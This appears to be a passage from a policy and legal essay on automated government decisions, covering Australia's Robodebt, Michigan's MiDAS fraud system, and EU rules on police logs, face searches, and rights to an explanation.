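The department could avoid a public court ruling by withdrawing the debt in dispute. It did this after Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, which left the court with nothing to decide. The case of Deanna Amato, a local government worker from Melbourne who had lost her tax refund to a Robodebt, went further. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders in *Amato v Commonwealth* declaring its demand invalid, because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the amount claimed. No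 judge gave full reasons because the government had conceded. That month, the government also stopped raising debts based solely on averaging.

### Legal advice that stayed inside

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Its report also shows that officials had been warned before the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia quoted its account at length:

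- In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, stressed that the law looked to actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply.
- In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that they should develop it.
- By early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change.

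The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed, a finding he has rejected. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz also advised that averaging alone could not support a debt, and the Department of Social Services left the advice as a draft. The Commission also found that officials had used deception to obtain the report published in 2017 by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose job was to check the scheme from outside.

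The people suing had settled their class action in 2021 for about A$112 million, on top of refunds. The Commission then released many thousands of documents, many of which the government had never produced in that lawsuit. Two class members used these documents to seek to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

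The government agreed in September 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Justice Beach approved the deal in June 2026. No court has ruled on the claim against the officials, though Justice Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017 to November 2019 than for 2015. The deal also covers close relatives who suffered psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

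People from whom the government recovered money can choose A$1,750 without proving harm. Those who want more must provide evidence, and one objector pointed out that people in severe hardship were the least able to obtain or keep it. The judge found the arrangement fair, and a court handling about 116,000 registered claims needs some way to sort them, but many of those claimants will again have to find old documents.

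### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS went into use in October 2013 and made fraud findings automatically until August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from a lawsuit against the contractors who helped to set it up, describes the process:

1. The program found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a claimant had received.
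2. It sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If she didn't reply in time (10 days online, 14 by post), it found that she had intentionally misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even if she had also stated that she hadn't meant to give false information.
4. It issued notices demanding the benefits back, with a penalty.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment, then intercepted her tax refunds and finally garnished her wages.

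Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS was not programmed to assess it. The system followed "logic trees", fixed sets of if-then rules that the agency wrote. A consulting firm, CSG, had suggested that an examiner review each recommended decision and that the agency make clear to claimants that they had to answer the questionnaire. The agency's new form did not tell claimants that failing to reply would count as fraud.

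The agency's system logged each stage a case passed through, such as "pending adjudication" and "issue closed", and who had moved it on. It entered "batch" if the program had done so. According to the log for Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, the program closed her fraud cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who had reviewed her file nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

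The agency's employees applied the same logic trees. Employees' names appeared beside all but one of the relevant entries in the file of another claimant, Michelle Davison, who won on appeal in 2017.

### Three notices and no explanation

A claimant whom MiDAS found guilty received two notices with the same title and form number. One gave the agency's reason for thinking it had overpaid her, such as that she had quit her job. The other accused her of misleading the agency or concealing information. Neither explained why the agency thought she had done so intentionally. A separate list showed the overpayments and a penalty of two to four times the amount.

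Khadija Cole's notice stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency claimed back $362 for each of those 13 weeks, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. The weekly figure looks like one quarter's wages, $9,534.85, divided by 13. A salaried worker would also earn the same amount every week, and Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't prove the figure was wrong. But a claimant who had worked for only three of those weeks would have needed to know the figure was an average.

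Many people never read their notices. Cole said she had received none. Teddy Broe's went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The post office returned several of Mendyk's letters as undeliverable, and the agency did nothing to make sure she knew of the findings. She conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly and had failed to keep her address up to date, but said the reporting error was unintentional.

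### What the state found when it looked again

In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

A broader review then covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and the claimant had not appealed. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of those decisions, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Across all the cases reviewed, about 44,000 findings were overturned, and the state promised $20.8 million in refunds.

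The state reversed cases in which staff had played some part less often than fully automated ones, but the rate was still high. In May 2017 it reported reversing 47.5% of the 14,454 it had reviewed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, the same mistake as Robodebt, which averaged income over a year.

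Some people whose cases were reversed had probably overclaimed, because the agency reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. The agency said it was often difficult to get those figures from employers. If a state agency struggled to get them, a claimant whose former boss didn't return her calls had little chance of doing so.

### The record and the letter

The agencies knew more about each decision than they told the person concerned:

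| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency had on record | The annual income, the averaged income and the person's own fortnightly reports | The employer's wage reports, the questionnaire and "batch" beside the program's steps |
| What it told the person | Her income didn't match the tax office's figure; later, that she owed a certain sum | The agency had overpaid her, she had misled it, and she owed the money plus a penalty |
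| What would have exposed the error at once | The averaged income next to her own reports, with a note of how the department calculated it | A note that the weekly wage was an average and that nobody had considered her intent |

If Michigan had entered every MiDAS decision in a Merkle tree and had a court co-sign the tree heads, Mendyk's lawyers could have proved that nobody had changed the word "batch" in her file. That would have been useful in a lawsuit, especially against a witness who testified otherwise. It would not have helped her when the agency began taking her tax refunds and wages in 2014, because she did not know about the decision and so would not have known to ask for the log.

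Telling people that a machine made the decision is useful, but telling them the grounds is more useful. Nearly half of the reviewed findings with some staff involvement also failed review, so a staff member's name on the notice would have given claimants too much reassurance. Mia could have spotted the mistake in her bill in a minute if she had seen "A$1,000" beside a fortnight when she had no job, whether a program or a clerk had entered it.

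### "They could have appealed"

The agencies' defence has some merit. A claimant knows her own work history better than any official, and an agency that pays hundreds of thousands of people can't interview each of them. Michigan also offered several levels of review, from the agency up to the state courts.

A federal appeals court partly accepted that defence. In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), four claimants were still suing two of the agency's supervisors. The majority held that the supervisors had qualified immunity, because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were unlawful when claimants could appeal before they lost any money. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The judges also wrote that it made no sense to let a computer make findings about intent, or to spread income evenly. Judge Batchelder, dissenting,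 would have let a jury decide whether claimants could have understood the accusations.

But the right to appeal depends on the notice. People who don't receive it can't appeal, and those who receive it without the grounds can only deny the accusation. The best evidence for this is the state's review of 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. About 70% of the findings were wrong or unsupported, so the agency could not treat a claimant's silence as an admission.

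Appealing on time didn't always help either. Grant Bauserman protested as soon as the agency accused him in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. In September the agency declared its own findings "null and void" and later returned the money. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

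Australia's experience also suggests that an appeal corrects only one decision, and an agency that loses can keep making the same mistake in every other case. A court could order the agency to stop, but only if someone took a case to court.

### Bauserman's lawsuit

Bauserman sued the Michigan agency in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. The state argued that he had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took a person's property. The ruling allowed his claim and Broe's to proceed, but excluded everyone from whom the agency had first collected before 9 March 2015, even if they had known little or nothing about it.

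In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The agency had argued that the unemployment law already provided a remedy. The majority replied that appeals under that law decided whether somebody was entitled to benefits and did not address the harm of losing property without a fair process. Two of the dissenting justices thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third, Justice Clement, would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, and thought this case did not meet it.

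Three months later the two sides settled for $20 million. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people eligible. People first heard of their debts in different ways, and Davison learned of hers from the federal tax authority. A deadline that runs from the first seizure is therefore fairer than one that runs from an unread notice, and a deadline that runs from the day the agency explained its decision would be fairer still.

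### Reasons, figures and method

Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and the US Department of Labor no longer allows the quarterly averaging that caused so many of the errors. Both changes improve the decision, but neither by itself requires the agency to show a claimant its calculation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) had reported a state audit's finding that people needed better explanations of why the agency was accusing them.

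An older federal law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, is closer to what claimants need. An agency that finds a discrepancy by matching certain government databases must verify the information independently before it cuts a federal benefit. It must also send the person its findings and give her a chance to contest them. The law covers matches that use federal records, so it probably did not apply when Michigan compared claims with wage reports from employers in the state.

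Australian law already required a debt notice to give the reason for the debt and a brief explanation. Robodebt went ahead anyway because the statement "your income was higher than you reported" looks like a reason. The Royal Commission recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions and publish the rules their programs follow. It also called for a body with the power to monitor such systems, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

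A change to Australia's Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their programs make using personal information. Researchers and journalists will find that useful, but Mia can't learn from a general policy which figure the department used for the second fortnight in March. European law gives some people a right to an explanation of their own case.

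A better rule would require every automated debt notice to contain the data, the calculation and the name of whoever checked it, or a statement that nobody did. Cole's notice would have needed one more sentence, explaining that the agency had divided a quarterly total by 13. Agencies sometimes object that such detail would teach people how to cheat. That is a fair reason to withhold which claims a program selects for checking, but honest claimants need to see the division to disprove the debt, and showing it would give cheats almost no help.

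## European rules on logs and access

Michigan accused people of fraud without showing them its calculations. In the European Union, a person accused this way can ask any organisation, public or private, what data it holds about her and what it uses the data for, and it must normally answer. The right is much weaker against the police, who can refuse in order to protect an investigation, so European law also lets a regulator check the data on her behalf.

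The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers banks, shops and most public offices, including benefits agencies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and prosecutors when they deal with crime. A regulation applies directly, but each country must write a directive into its own law, so police rules differ somewhat between countries. The AI Act, a regulation from 2024, adds duties for certain software.

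### What police databases must log

Article 25 of the Directive requires police systems to log every time somebody collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. When somebody consults or discloses data, the log must make it possible to establish the date, the time and the justification and, as far as possible, who did it and who received the data. A detective who looks up a car's owner and emails the result to another force should therefore leave two entries.

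Police may use these logs only to check that their handling of data was lawful, to monitor themselves, to protect the data's integrity and security, and in criminal proceedings. A defence lawyer can rely on the last of these purposes. Someone suing the police in a civil court is in a weaker position because the list doesn't mention civil claims, though she could argue that her lawsuit is a check on whether the police handled the data lawfully.

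Each country has an independent data protection authority, and police must give it the logs on request. Article 25 doesn't give the same right to the person whose data an officer looked at. It also sets no minimum period for keeping logs and doesn't require them to record what appeared on the screen. Britain's regulator, the ICO, reads the British version of the rule more broadly. It advises that if someone suspects an officer of looking up a neighbour on the Police National Computer, the log should show what information was available to the officer at the time.

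Most police systems have had to keep such logs since May 2018. Countries could give systems set up before May 2016 an extra five years if updating them took disproportionate effort, and in exceptional cases they could extend the deadline to 6 May 2026, which has now passed.

### Britain drops the reason

The UK wrote Article 25 into its own law before it left the EU. Section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Logging of law enforcement processing*, deleted the words "justification for, and" from both places where they appeared in that law. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the change took effect in August 2025. British police no longer have to log a justification, but they must still log the date, the time and, as far as possible, the officer's identity.

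The government said the change would save about 1.5 million hours of police time a year, or roughly nine hours for each officer in the UK. It also argued that an officer misusing a database would be unlikely to enter the true reason. Critics, including the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, replied that Parliament was removing a safeguard against police abuse.

American plate reader logs offer evidence both for and against requiring officers to record a reason for each search. Officers typed nonsense that nobody noticed, but the Texas abortion search came to light through its stated reason. Even a false reason commits an officer to an explanation. If no reason was recorded, an investigator has to ask the officer years later why he made the search, and he can say he has forgotten.

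Software could save most of the time by copying the incident number from the dispatch system into the log. The Directive's preamble seems to allow something similar, since it suggests that the justification for a search could be worked out from the identity of the person who made it. That works well for a detective with one open case but poorly for a control-room operator who runs hundreds of checks a day.

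### What the AI Act will require of a face search

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk and lists them in its Annex III. The list includes remote biometric identification, which means picking out a person, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing a face or another physical trait with a database. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out what the logs of these systems must contain at a minimum:

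- the date and time when each use started and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data "for which the search has led to a match";
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

In the invented pharmacy case, Paul Whitlock's lawyer would have learned much more from such a log than from the words "investigative means", including the start times of the analyst's three searches and the name of the database. But the minimum contents don't include the other 39 faces, the scores or the software version.

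The word "match" is also ambiguous for police systems that return forty faces for any photo. If every returned face is a match, the log must keep all three versions of the pharmacy photo. If only the face the analyst picked is a match, the log need keep only the last version, and the lawyer can't rerun the two searches that ranked another man first.

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests fuller logs. It lists common contents, including the model's version and settings, its outputs and the sources of its input data. In one example, a face recognition system for clocking in at work also logs the confidence level, the camera and any software updates. A police force that followed this example would keep a better record than one that met only the legal minimum.

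Article 14 requires at least two competent, trained people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. But police, border and asylum authorities can skip the second person if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 12 requires the log to name the people who carried out the Article 14 check, so an exempt authority may be able to argue that it has nobody to name. A second checker is useful only if they don't know what the first decided, and the log could show this by recording when each opened the image.

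Under Articles 19 and 26, the software company and the police must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short, given that Craig Johnson's lawyers in Maryland waited nearly a year for the state to tell them that a face search had taken place.

Article 26 also covers police who search for a suspect after the event, as in the pharmacy case. They must get approval from a judge, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime, which is how most of the American cases began. Police must record every use in the police file, including uses that need no approval. Regulators can ask to see the entries, without sensitive operational details, and receive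 yearly reports. Police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output.

Article 49 requires police to register their high-risk systems in a section of an EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. There is less reason to hide the name of a face-matching program than the details of an operation. Detroit or London can publish which program its police use without helping thieves avoid it, and a lawyer who doesn't know the name can't look up the program's error rates.

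### Which of these duties apply now

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force six days earlier. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
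|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 25 | Log who consulted police data, when and why | May 2018, or May 2026 at the latest for old systems |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Assess and register live face searches in public places before use | February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 49 | Register police systems in the closed section | August 2026 on paper |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the part AI played in a decision | August 2026 on paper |
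| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Log face searches, check results twice, keep logs for six months, note each use in the police file | December 2027 |
| The same four articles, for systems that public authorities already use | As above | August 2030 at the latest |

Police who want to use live cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, according to the rule as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A court or other authority can then approve its use. In urgent cases, police can register the system afterwards.

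Police who buy face-search software before December 2027 can wait until August 2030 to comply, unless the maker significantly changes its design. The preamble to the 2026 regulation extends this to later copies of the same model. A force could therefore install a program in 2029 without the new logs if the company had sold the same model in Europe before December 2027.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone Article 86, but it did postpone Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, so a police lawyer could argue that no system is high-risk yet. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", as quoted in DATUREX's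 *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, and that the list is already law. No court seems to have settled the question, and the police lawyer's argument looks slightly stronger to the extent that the duty depends on the classification.

### No duty to make logs tamper-evident

None of these provisions expressly requires a tamper-evident log. Article 29 of the Directive comes closest, requiring police to take measures to prevent the unauthorised modification or deletion of stored data, and to make it possible to find out later who entered which data and when. These measures work mainly against intruders and staff who access data without authorisation. The article doesn't require a force to hash its log or give anyone else a copy of the hash.

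A lawyer could still argue from other parts of the Directive that police should use Merkle trees. Police must be able to demonstrate that they handled data lawfully, and they must take account of the state of the art when they choose security measures. Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees since 2013, so the method is no longer experimental. A regulator might accept this argument and order a police force to use them, but no regulator has to.

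Under the AESIA guide, records should be complete and protected from unauthorised changes, and any destruction should be documented. The guide recommends access controls, spare servers and separate copies for everyday use, but does not mention hashes or signatures.

The technical standards could fill the gap. The AI Act presumes that a company meets its requirements if it follows the official European standards, so the standards' wording will matter more to most companies than the Act's. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, has a clause on protecting logs and another on remote biometric identification. The clause on protecting logs shares one page with the clauses on storage and retention, which leaves little room for detail. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), a related international standard was at the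 final-draft stage in June, and neither text was complete. The committee could still require companies to support sending a daily tree head to an outside body, which would be inexpensive.

### Dates and reasons, but rarely names

A Finnish bank employee, who was also a customer of the bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times the previous year. The bank later dismissed him. In 2018 he asked who had looked, on which dates and why. The bank explained that someone with his surname owed money to a client he advised, and staff had wanted to know whether he was the debtor, which could have meant a conflict of interest. It refused to name the staff.

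In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), decided in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled a bank customer to the dates and purposes of consultations of his personal data. It did not normally entitle him to the names of employees who had consulted the data under the bank's authority and on its instructions. He could have the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and only after the employees' rights had been weighed.

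The compromise is sensible for a bank, where an angry customer might go looking for a junior clerk. It is weaker in a case like that of the Georgia police chief who tracked his former girlfriend. She might recognise his name, but an entry giving only "14 March, criminal investigation" would mean nothing to her. The Court's reasoning depends on employees following instructions, so she could argue that it doesn't protect an officer who searches for his own purposes. But she needs evidence of that to get his name, and she may have none without it.

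*Pankki S* interprets the GDPR and does not cover police processing. But Article 14 of the Directive has similar wording and also entitles a person to learn the purposes for which police process her data. The Directive's definition of processing includes consultation, so a court could extend the ruling to police lookups, subject to the exceptions for investigations. British police no longer have to log a reason for a lookup, so they would find it harder to give one.

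### A secret formula and a ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, would not properly explain it, citing trade secrecy. She won her case before the Austrian authorities but still could not enforce her right to an explanation.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what the GDPR requires a company to tell someone about an automated decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used to turn the person's data into the result, in a form they can understand. Sending them a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data about them would have changed the outcome might be.

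In the invented Robodebt case, one sentence might have been enough for Mia: "If we had used your real income for each fortnight, you would owe nothing."

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the claimant can see. This takes the first decision away from the company, which has an incentive to call too much secret. The Court also held that a country can't have a rule that automatically excludes access to trade secrets. The regulator or judge still has to understand the material without the claimant there to point out errors, so the arrangement works best when they appoint an expert.

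The right to an explanation applies mainly to automated decisions, so an agency might try to avoid these duties by saying that an official made the final decision. The Court limited this argument in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it.

Unlike the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police, doesn't include the logic of an automated decision in the information a person can request. Article 11 of the Directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them with safeguards, but an officer who glances at the system's output before making a stop can say that he made the decision himself. Article 86 of the AI Act would help, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, whether or not a person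 was involved.

### The hospital with no log

In the early 1990s, a Finnish nurse who was being treated for HIV at the hospital where she worked came to suspect that her colleagues had read her file, which staff could open freely. The hospital later didn't renew her contract. In 1996 she asked the authorities to find out who had opened the file. The hospital couldn't tell, because its system kept only the last five consultations, recorded by department but not by person, and deleted those records when the file went back to the archive.

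The patient sued, and the Finnish courts rejected her claim because she couldn't prove that anyone had read her file without permission. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Finnish courts had overlooked the hospital's poor record-keeping. If the hospital had restricted access to the people treating her, or kept a log of everyone who opened her file, she would have had a better chance in court. Finland had therefore violated her right to respect for private life. The Court awarded her nearly €14,000 in damages.

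The judges held that Finland had to give her practical protection against a colleague reading her file, though they did not find that one had. They said a right to sue was not enough when the hospital's records made the case impossible to prove. Colorado similarly lets juries draw an inference from missing body camera footage, but the Finnish case concerns a failure to build a proper log. American courts applying *Youngblood* would ask whether the hospital had acted in bad faith, and it probably hadn't.

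The ruling comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, so it also matters in Britain. Its reasoning should apply to police data, since a face search or a plate search is at least as hard for an outsider to detect as a colleague opening a medical file. Governments can point out that the hospital had almost no log, whereas a modern police force has a partial one. The judgment doesn't settle how large a gap in the log has to be before it counts against the police. The nurse also waited twelve years from her first complaint to the judgment.

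### A mistaken stop

Suppose that a thief steals a suitcase at a railway station in an EU country whose law closely follows the Directive. Police run a search using a still from the security video, and an analyst picks Elena from the candidate list. Two weeks later, a patrol handcuffs her on her way to work. She shows them a boarding pass that proves she was abroad at the time of the theft, and they release her after forty minutes without charging her. All of this happens in December 2026.

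| What Elena wants | Whom she asks | What may stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Her data, where they came from and why the police have them | The police | The thief is still free and an answer could harm the investigation |
| When officers looked her up, and for what purpose | The police, citing *Pankki S* | The same exception; officers' names are harder still to get |
| A check of the logs | The data protection authority | It may tell her only that it has checked |
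| Removal of the false link to the theft | The police | They may need to keep the entry as evidence |
| The other faces on the list | The police or a court | They are other people's data, and she isn't a defendant |
| The program's name and an explanation of its role | The police, citing Article 86 | The article may have no effect yet, and the register is closed |
| Compensation | A court | She has to show that the police broke data protection law |

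She starts by sending the police a written request, which is normally free. The reply could contain her photo, her place on the list and her score, all of which are arguably data about her. If the police refuse, they must normally tell her in writing and explain why, but they can leave out the reasons if giving them would defeat the purpose of the refusal. They must still document the reasons and show them to the regulator. A refusal may last only as long as necessary, so she can ask again once police have caught the thief.

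Elena can also go through the regulator, which has the power to see all the personal data and the logs. It could discover that the analyst ran three searches, or that Elena was seventeenth on the list. But it only has to tell her that it has made the necessary checks and that she can go to court.

The Belgian authorities refused a man a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. When he asked for access to the police data held on him, the regulator told him only that it had made the necessary checks. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that he must be able to challenge the regulator's decision in court. The judge must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind it, even if the man can't see all of them. Someone who got the same answer after an AI-assisted enforcement action would have the same right, but would have to pay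 a lawyer to challenge a file they hadn't read.

If the police had charged her, national rules on criminal files could have replaced the Directive's access rights. A separate EU law, Directive 2012/13, gives suspects access to the material evidence for and against them, and lets people in custody see the documents they need to challenge their detention. A New Jersey defendant can now usually learn which face search tool police used, but a European defendant may or may not be able to, depending on what went into the file and how her national courts interpret the word "evidence". Until Article 26 takes effect, the AI Act doesn't oblige police to record the search in the file.

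If a neighbouring country's police ran the search, Elena would face fewer complications than Francisco Arteaga, whose prosecutors said the New York records were out of reach. She can complain to a single regulator, which must pass the complaint on if another regulator is responsible. Regulators in different countries generally have to answer each other's requests within a month. A non-profit organisation can also bring the complaint for her.

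Her most urgent task is to stop the police from deleting the log. If she writes to them a month after the stop, they take two months to refuse, and she then complains to the regulator, it has three months to update her on the complaint before she can sue it for delay. That adds up to six months, the shortest retention period the AI Act allows. The Directive, which governs her stop, sets no minimum, though her own country may have set one. Her first letter should therefore ask the police to keep the search log, the photo and the candidate list as evidence, and she should send the regulator a copy the same day.
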